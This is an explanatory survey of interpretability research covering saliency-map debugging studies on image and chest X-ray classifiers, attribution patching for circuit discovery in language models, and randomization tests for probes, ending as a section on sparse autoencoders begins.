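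## Do saliency maps help people find a faulty model?

Even an accurate map is of little use for debugging if people who see it still approve a faulty model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers: misleading backgrounds, wrong training labels, re-initialized weights and unfamiliar inputs. They compared the maps numerically, then asked 54 people to judge models with these faults.

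### Four planted faults

For the first fault, they trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. An ideal map would highlight the background and leave out the animal. Across 190 images, maps from 13 of 15 methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.44 to 0.70 to this ideal, while random noise scored almost zero.

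The exceptions were SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which scored below 0.1. Both did very well against a second reference, which weighted the ideal by the method's own map of the empty background, but a high score on this second comparison mainly shows that adding an animal doesn't change how the method scores the background. All these scores come from the faulty network, so they don't show whether the maps would leave out the background for a sound network.

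The maps were less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels. They then compared two maps of the same image, one from a network trained with the image's correct label and one from a network trained with an incorrect label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This is weak evidence against the maps, because a network that has memorised a bird as a "dog" may still be using the bird's pixels.

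Re-initializing the weights confirmed that the maps from guided backpropagation and its relatives don't depend on the higher layers. In the test of unfamiliar inputs, networks trained on other things received pictures of clothes. The gradient map from an ImageNet network had a similarity of 0.57 with the map from a network trained on clothes, although the rank correlation was about zero. Someone comparing the two maps by eye could easily miss the fault.

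### What the testers relied on

The 54 participants, most of whom had some machine learning experience, acted as quality-assurance testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend each model for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three of the five models.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
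|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with a fixed background for each breed | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Wrong predictions were the main reason participants rejected the model trained on random labels, the one whose last layer had random weights, and the one that had to classify unfamiliar dog breeds. People who can recognise the breeds can spot such faults without a saliency map.

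The background fault is harder to notice because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so the predictions would have looked right. Most participants said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was two points lower for the faulty model than for the sound one, so the maps probably helped, but some participants still recommended the faulty model. With integrated gradients, the average rating was slightly higher for the faulty model (3.05) than for the sound one (2.81).

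The study had no group that judged the models without maps, so it cannot show how much the maps contributed. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that people might rely less on predictions in a task where they have no expertise.

### Suspected and unsuspected cues

People checking a model often don't know what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using dog photographs, knee X-rays and hand X-rays. They added a cue (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

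The table gives the similarity between maps of hand X-rays that contained the cue and an ideal map that highlighted only the cue.

| Network and cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound, tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

A user who suspects the tag can therefore take an X-ray that has one, compute the map for the suspected class and see whether the tag lights up. But a highlighted tag does not prove that the network is faulty, because the maps of sound networks resembled the ideal map almost as much. The measure may exaggerate this problem, since the ideal map is almost entirely empty and any mostly dark map will resemble it. Guided backpropagation scored highest for the tag with both networks, as expected, because it redraws sharp shapes.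 No method did well with the blur, which has no distinct object to highlight.

A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one, where no map can highlight it. The map could then reveal the fault only by looking odd in some other way. For guided backpropagation, the faulty and sound networks' maps of ordinary hand X-rays had a similarity of 0.75, so the fault would be easy to miss. For the other three methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale and doesn't support their claim that the maps give no sign of a fault. But a difference of this size is only weak evidence of a fault, because Black and colleagues found larger ones between networks that differed only in their starting weights.

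*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. Evaluations like these compare faulty networks with sound ones, but someone checking a model usually has only that model.

The 2022 study also included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible misleading cues. Participants who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4, with or without the warning. With SmoothGrad the median was 3 in both groups, so the maps made people less confident in the model but did not lead them to reject it. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images.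 Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people need to know which cue to test for.

### Chest X-rays

Medical researchers often use saliency maps to show where a disease is, although the maps were not designed for this. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight methods on networks that detect pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and pneumonia. They compared the maps with marked regions, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect match.

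| What marked the region | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier markings, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which groups integrated gradients scores into regions, was the only method significantly better than the fixed average. But it failed the weight randomization test on both datasets, so the method that localized best was not the most sensitive to what the network had learned. Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained for localization when the doctor needs a location. This is sensible, but such a network doesn't explain the classifier's decision.

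Guided backpropagation passed a test that randomized every layer of the model, not just the last. To pass, a method's map had to change more after randomization than its maps of two different X-rays typically differ from each other. This standard is lenient for a method that redraws the image, because chest X-rays look much alike.

A repeatability test compared saliency maps from two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starts. On pneumothorax, the similarity between the maps ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI, compared with 0.98 for two networks trained to locate the disease. Changing the architecture as well lowered XRAI's similarity to 0.49. A doctor could therefore see a different area highlighted after the hospital retrains its model, even if every map is correct.

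Radiologists also disagree about where a finding begins and ends, so a fairer comparison includes how well they locate findings themselves. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 chest X-rays, and three others marked the findings independently. Grad-CAM was generally the most accurate of seven saliency methods on these images, but its highest score fell inside the outline 29% less often, on average, than the second group's marks did. For lung lesions the gap was 66%. The network was excellent at detecting pacemakers, tubes and other devices, but Grad-CAM's highest score landed on the device only 36% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the radiologists' marks.

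Poor agreement with a radiologist can mean that the map misrepresents the network, that the network relies on something other than the disease, or both. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A network could detect the disease from the tube, and a faithful map would then highlight the tube and score poorly, even though it would reveal the kind of problem a debugger is looking for. *MedicalPatchNet*, which proposes a chest X-ray classifier with built-in explanations, describes a more innocent mismatch: radiologists often outline all of an enlarged heart, whereas a network may need only the edges. Comparing the map with an outline cannot separate these explanations, but removing the tube from the image and running the network again would help.

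Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested a more practical use. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one hospital, then evaluated 303,768 decisions per model there and at two other sites, in the USA and Vietnam. Grad-CAM hit the finding at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. They also added a measure of how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest to an error detector based on the model's confidence. This never raised the detector's area under the curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect detection) by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, the relation between concentration and correctness reversed between hospitals, which made the detector worse.

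This is strong evidence against using that score to catch individual errors. A person looking at many maps might still notice a systematic fault, such as a network that always relies on the tag.

These studies also lack evidence that maps improve doctors' decisions. Arun and colleagues cite an experiment on diabetic eye disease in which adding maps to the model's prediction did not further improve clinicians' performance. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites a survey in which clinicians regarded explanations as a way to justify their decisions. A map can do harm if it makes a decision feel justified when the model is wrong.

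Experience may not prevent this. The students in Bhusal and colleagues' study all had at least a year's experience in computer vision, yet they gave higher trust ratings to adversarially trained networks, which were less accurate on CIFAR-10. But the researchers did not ask them to find a fault.

### Shortcuts that maps did expose

Maps have nevertheless helped people find real shortcuts, such as the classifier's use of hairstyles to tell doctors from nurses. Hairstyle occupied a visible region, appeared in the images being inspected, and people could recognise it as irrelevant to the job. Selvaraju and colleagues then confirmed their suspicion by counting images and retraining.

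Looking at many images together makes a repeated cue easier to notice. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages saliency scores over named parts of the image, such as "person", "rock" and "sea". In action photographs where climbing, diving and fishing each tended to appear in a particular environment, the averages showed that one network relied heavily on the surroundings. A second network, trained on less biased data, gave more weight to the person and generally less to the surroundings. The averages also revealed a remaining fault in the second network, which still gave the person relatively little weight for diving and fishing.

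Software can do some of the inspection of saliency maps. *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained 31 cat-and-dog classifiers, some of them on cat pictures with a red dot in the top right corner. A vision-language model checked 20 training images per classifier, and the share it flagged had an absolute correlation of 0.70 with whether the classifier had trained on the dots. That share also included wrong predictions, so the result doesn't isolate the maps' contribution.

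The choice of method also matters. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) planted a known cue and found that a smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients showed the cue better than the ordinary version, as the paper's faithfulness tests had predicted. This may not hold for other cues, because SmoothGrad-Squared's maps were the least similar to the ideal map in the test with birds and dogs.

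Asking people to predict what a model will do next is a stricter test of understanding. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which participants studied five examples and then predicted the model's output for seven new images. One model had learned a biased way to tell huskies from wolves, so participants could not predict its answers just from knowing about dogs. Participants were worse at predicting a model with uninformative explanations than with no explanation, which is a reason to check a method before giving its maps to users.

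Some biases don't correspond to a particular region of the image that a saliency map could highlight. If a classifier scores white dogs higher than brown ones, a correct map may highlight the dog in both cases. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses this bias as an example of what its AI agent should look for. The agent proposes possible biases, writes code to test them on the classifier, and revises its hypotheses based on the scores. It can therefore test for colour even if the user never suspected it mattered.

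## How are gradients used to find circuits inside language models?

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a score called a logit. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose main parts are attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLPs, small networks that process each token position separately. Each part adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later parts take as input. A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together produce a particular behaviour, such as choosing the right verb form.

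Researchers look for circuits by changing something inside the model and seeing how the output changes. Large models have too many possible changes to test each one, so researchers use gradients to predict which ones will matter. The formula is almost the same as the one used for some saliency maps, but researchers can check each prediction by making the change and measuring its effect.

### Replacing one activation at a time

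Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one fact. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". In the second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The output is measured as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which is positive for the first prompt and negative for the second. Researchers call this task indirect object identification.

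The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores its activations, the numbers that each part outputs. The researcher then runs the model on the second prompt but overwrites one activation with its stored value. If the measure is −3 without the change and 2 with it, changing that activation alone is enough to switch the answer, so it must carry information about who is giving the bag.

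The two prompts are similar so that patching singles out the parts of the model that respond to the difference between them. Many other parts recognise English, or predict that a name comes next, and behave the same way on both prompts, so patching them changes nothing.

Every patch takes a separate forward pass, and a model has many parts to patch. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 connections between the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. One prompt pair is rarely enough, and patching k parts on n examples takes about n × k passes (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025).

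### One backward pass for all the patches

Let m be the output measure, a the activation in the run under study and a′ its replacement from the other run. For a small change, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇m(a)

This estimate is called attribution patching. One forward pass on each prompt gives a and a′ for every part of the model, and a single backward pass gives all the gradients. Nanda calculates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. The estimate takes about as much compute as four forward passes, so it is roughly 30,000 times faster.

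Hanna and colleagues note that the formula is "essentially identical" to the gradient multiplied by the difference between an input and its baseline. Here the baseline is the other prompt, and the gradient is taken at an activation inside the network instead of at a pixel. The sign is reversed because the estimate is for a move from the input to the baseline.

The estimate therefore fails on m(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), the saturating function on which gradient times input also fails. Patching a from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. In the other direction, the estimate is too large. Patching a from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but the slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is (2 − 0) × 1 = 2.

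Averaging the gradient along the path, as integrated gradients does, gives the correct effects, −1 for the first patch and 1 for the second. In practice, software averages over a few points. Hanna and colleagues use five. Here, the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate for the first patch is −0.8.

In a real model, averaging gradients along a path gives the exact effect of a patch only if one activation changes while everything else that feeds into the later layers stays fixed. This would require separate passes for each part of the model and lose most of the time saved by using gradients. Hanna and colleagues instead blend the two prompts' input embeddings and average the gradients from the blended inputs, so all activations change together. This works well in many cases, but it no longer guarantees the exact effect of a single patch.

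### Where the estimate misses important parts

Nanda compared the gradient estimates with the measured effects of patching in GPT-2 small. They agreed well for the outputs of attention heads and for most layers, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP. Replacing the whole residual stream is a large change, and the model's normalization steps, which rescale the stream, respond to it nonlinearly. The first MLP seems to extend the model's table of token embeddings. The model has about 50,000 separate tokens, and a linear approximation between two of them is unlikely to describe how it processes either.

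Nanda proposed the method for generating hypotheses that researchers would then test more strictly. A false alarm does little harm here, because a real patch will expose it, but missing an important part is worse, because nobody will think to patch that part.

Kramár and colleagues looked for such misses in the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. Many came from attention. An attention head weights each earlier token by comparing a query with a key and passing the results through a softmax. When only one key changes, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve of the comparison score s, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If a patch lowers s from 5 to −5, the weight falls by 0.99, but extrapolating from the slope at 5 gives a fall of only 0.07. To fix this, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together, this takes less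 compute than two extra forward passes.

Other misses came from effects that cancel out. Suppose a part raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers. Its true effect is 0.1, but if the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −1.0, the estimated total is zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore block the gradient through one layer at a time, compute a new estimate each time and average the absolute values. This recovered three neurons whose effects had been badly underestimated. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects were cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect effects.

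### From scores to circuits

Researchers usually find a circuit by scoring the connections between a model's parts, called edges, and keeping the highest-scoring ones. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored edges with attribution patching on three tasks whose circuits people had already worked out by hand. Their method recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, an automatic search that uses real patches, on two of the three tasks.

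It did so without accurately predicting the effects of the patches. On a task about completing Python documentation, the estimated and measured effects had an R² of only 0.27. Syed and colleagues infer from the fitted line's slope of 0.53 that the estimates are about double the measured effects. That doesn't follow, because two sets of scores with equal spread and this weak a correlation would give about the same slope. For a few outlying edges, though, Syed and colleagues traced the output along the whole path and found that the curve flattened out, so those estimates were too large. They also caution that circuits found by hand are imperfect, so agreement with them is only a rough measure.

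Hanna and colleagues tested the circuits on the model instead. They left the edges in the circuit alone, replaced all the others with their values from the other prompt, and measured the output. If b is the full model's result on the original prompt, b′ its result on the other prompt and c the circuit's result, then

faithfulness = (c − b′) / (b − b′)

One study compared plain gradients, averaged gradients and real patches on six tasks in GPT-2 small. One task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. With plain gradients, the circuits for this task were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. Plain gradients had given a low importance score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, and little else in the circuit can work without that edge. Averaged gradients avoided this mistake. On indirect object identification, where a circuit that fully reproduces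 the model's behaviour would score 1, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while those from real patches passed 0.8.

Averaging improved the circuits, but not every aspect of the estimate. On every task, the averaged scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the real effects, higher than the plain scores had. But their total error was not consistently smaller, and they ranked the full set of edges less accurately. They were better mainly at picking out the top 50 or so edges, which matter most to a small circuit.

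Two circuits can also share many parts and still behave differently. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming an item's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, shared 58% of their nodes. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring overlap cannot replace testing faithfulness.

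### Features that people can read

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a circuit of neurons can be hard to interpret. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, first used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + error

Here vᵢ is the direction for feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, b is a constant, and the error is what the dictionary fails to capture. They treated the features and errors as parts of the model and estimated the effect of patching each one. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", for example, they estimated the effect on the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The plain estimate was accurate except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, as Nanda had found, so they averaged the gradient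 over ten points.

In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's performance at matching verbs to subjects, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because the circuits also included error terms, each of which holds many dimensions. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also describe a readable circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", in which some features detect whether the subject is singular and others carry that information past the relative clause. That circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it left most of the behaviour unexplained.

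As a practical test, they trained a text classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. A person then inspected the features in its circuit and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-classified group, such as male nurses, rose from 24% to 76%, and to 89% after retraining. This repair needed no new labelled examples, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues had needed new photographs to fix their classifier, which used hairstyles to tell doctors from nurses. The rise in accuracy is also evidence that the chosen features carried the bias.

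### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for this kind of research, compare methods on four tasks and four models. They compute the faithfulness f of circuits that keep a share k of the edges, for ten values of k from 0.1% to 100%, and measure how far the resulting curve is from 1:

distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

A distance of 0 is perfect. The table gives some of the results.

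| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patches, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Too slow |
| Plain gradients, edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Gradients averaged over blended inputs, edges | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
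| Gradients averaged over blended activations, edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Plain gradients, whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Averaging gradients over blended inputs worked best overall, though plain gradients did slightly better on the hard science questions. Scoring whole nodes worked badly, probably because keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing edges.

Real patches did much worse on Qwen-2.5 than the estimates of them did. Mueller and colleagues had used fewer examples for the real patches because these are slow to run. They also point out that the effect of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. On a small model they had trained to contain a known circuit, real patches found the right edges less reliably than random scores did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect).

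The benchmark measures whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, so a good result does not prove that a method predicts the effects of patches well. Mueller and colleagues themselves describe the plain estimate of a patch's effect as poor. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses attribution patching to find the neurons behind different tasks, nevertheless infers from the benchmark that the method predicts these effects well.

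*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants who combined several methods or filtered out parts with unstable effects did particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark.

### Better estimates of the same patch

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Its rules treat attention weights and the scale factor in each normalization step as constants. The activation function GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and the rules treat Φ(x) as a constant too. At x = −1, GELU's true slope is −0.08, but the rule uses 0.16 instead. The method still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

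Jafari and colleagues used modified backpropagation to estimate the effects of patching GPT-2 Large on 100 prompt pairs about indirect objects. For whole MLP layers, the estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of real patches, compared with 0.006 for plain gradients. The gains for attention were smaller. Several earlier versions of modified backpropagation failed the randomization tests, but the versions that Sixt and colleagues analysed let only positive contributions through, and the rules Jafari and colleagues used can keep negative ones. For linear layers, one of the permitted rules is equivalent to gradient times input. More importantly, Jafari and colleagues could compare each score with a measured effect, so they did not have to assume that modifying the gradient improved it.

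Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ = a′ − a and H the Hessian of the measure,

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ ∇m · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Software can compute Hδ with one extra backward pass, without building the full matrix H. For large changes, the patch is split into several steps and each step is corrected. The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of all effects.

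| Model and task | Plain gradient | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

In Pythia-410M the changes were so large that a single correction overshot. On factual recall even five steps barely helped, so the estimates are still unreliable there. The correction also assumes a smooth function, so it would not improve the estimate for the patch from 2 to 0 in the example above, where the first and second derivatives at 2 are both zero.

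An extra term that is large compared with the first-order estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be wrong. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest real effect but ranked 27th by the first-order estimate. Its extra term was large enough to flag it, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, the recommended threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. False alarms do little harm here, since they only lead to an unnecessary correction.

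*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a small number of real patches to learn the typical errors of attribution patching, then adjusts the other estimates to correct for them.

### A score that can be wrong

An attribution patching score estimates how much the output would change if a researcher made one specified replacement. Researchers can therefore measure the estimate's error and find its cause, as Kramár and colleagues did with attention. Most saliency maps can't be checked this way because nobody has agreed what number a pixel's score should equal.

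Gradients are no more trustworthy inside a language model than at a pixel. Gradient times input also estimates the effect of setting a pixel to zero, but doing so produces images unlike those in training. A patched activation at least has a value that the model produces on a real prompt, although the model may never produce that value together with the other activations in that run.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimate as a filter. They rank all the parts by estimated effect and then patch them in that order, which removes false alarms. To look for important parts the ranking missed, they patch random groups of the remaining parts and compare groups that contain a given part with groups that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any part still undiscovered. They advise patching whole layers directly, because there are few of them and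 the linear estimate is likely to be poor.

Not every study tests its own conclusions by patching. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) defines a circuit for sums written in digits as the top 1% of MLP units by attribution score. On sums written in words, the models were almost always wrong when this circuit had low scores, and accuracy rose with the scores. The scores are therefore useful for predicting mistakes, but the correlation doesn't show that the circuit's activity causes the right answers, as a patching test could.

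### When the patch itself misleads

Even a perfect estimate of patching's effects would have patching's limits, because a patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. A part of the model with the same activation on both prompts gets a score of zero, just as a black pixel does with a black baseline. The John and Mary prompts therefore show how the model chooses which name to give, but not how it knows that a name should come next. Mueller and colleagues note that swapping in a random name would change the task to preferring the right name over a random one, which is easier than working out who received the bag.

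The choice of output measure also affects the estimates. One common choice, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. Without a patch it is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the plain estimate is zero for every part of the model. Syed and colleagues avoided it for this reason, but averaging the gradient over blended inputs makes it usable.

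Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus on such choices. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give advice on them in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In the forum version of the guide, they explain that probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. They prefer the difference between two logits, but this can also mislead. If the difference is −3 on one prompt and 3 on the other, a patch that wiped out both logits would bring it to 0 and appear to restore half of the right behaviour.

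Redundancy is harder to handle. Two heads that can each supply the answer behave like the inputs of min(x₁ + x₂, 1) in the deletion and insertion tests. Each head scores zero when a patch removes it alone, but gets full credit when a patch restores it in a run where both are off. Nanda therefore distinguishes patches that test whether a part is necessary from those that test whether it is sufficient.

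GPT-2 small contains backup heads that change their behaviour when an earlier head fails, so removing the earlier head may have little effect even though the model normally relies on it. Nanda points out that the gradient can be more informative than the patch in this case. The backup heads compensate for the full change, but nonlinearly, so the gradient's linear estimate will probably still give the earlier head a large score, though perhaps with the wrong sign.

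The circuit also describes the model only on prompts like those used to find it. A head that moves names in sentences about John and Mary could do something different in a legal contract or a computer program.

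## Do newer interpretability tools pass randomization tests?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time flagged parts of its brain as predicting the emotional situations. That analysis tested many small volumes without correcting for the number of tests. At a threshold of 5%, 10,000 tests on pure noise give about 500 false positives.

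*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It cites cases where saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction produced plausible findings on networks with random weights. Its own example runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Some directions in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance.

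Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations, as the paper acknowledges, but not every such finding, because a random network still passes on information about its input. The paper therefore proposes comparing a trained network with random networks instead of with chance.

### Randomization as a hypothesis test

The researcher first chooses a family of randomized models, called the null, and a statistic T, such as a probe's accuracy. The next step is to apply the whole method to the trained model and to B models from the null. The p-value is then

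p = (1 + number of randomized models with T at least as high as the trained model's) / (B + 1)

If the trained model were no different from the B random models, it would be equally likely to take any rank among all B + 1 models. With B = 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With B = 100, it is 1/101, or about 0.0099. If three of the 100 random models match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

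Twenty random models are therefore enough for a single test at the 5% level, but not for testing every layer. With 12 layers, a Bonferroni correction requires p to be at most 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 random models. The paper also says that no dead-salmon findings can remain if the null randomizes all the weights. That is too strong, because a test at the 5% level can still let through up to 5% of them.

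*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 100 randomized models in each of three experiments. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on randomized versions of BERT. Trained BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the randomized versions grew in the later layers. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on trained BERT than on the randomized versions only in the middle layers.

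The third experiment used the language model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Comparing the trained layers only with guessing would have overstated what they added, because some of the information was already in the embeddings.

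The choice of statistic matters as much as the choice of null. For attribution methods, the paper suggests using the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of interventions as the statistic T. But in a linear model w · x, the gradient predicts the effect of every change exactly, whether w is trained or random. T would be 1 for every model, so the p-value would also be 1 and the method would fail the test despite working perfectly. The test suits claims about what training has produced, but not claims that a method correctly measures what a network does, because such a method should work on a random network too.

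### Probes that learn the task themselves

Researchers studying probes had independently developed a similar control. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomized the labels instead of the network. They gave every word a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe can do this only by memorizing the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

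On ELMo, an early language model, a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%. The two are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the first has a selectivity (real-label accuracy minus random-label accuracy) of only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the second. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the first probe's selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real labels.

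They also applied the linear probe to a network with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings.

| Activations | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Judged by probe accuracy alone, training added almost nothing to ELMo's second layer. But words are harder to identify from that layer, so Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe there relies more on something ELMo learned from context.

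The table also shows a weakness of control tasks. The same probe does better on random labels with some activations than with others, so its score depends on the activations as well as on its capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after its own method reached 74.5% on random labels. That method would have ranked last on selectivity, while the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

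Later work tailors the control to the alternative explanation it needs to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes at the main layers outperform this second control.

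### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers hope that each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary corresponds to something a person can name, such as legal terminology.

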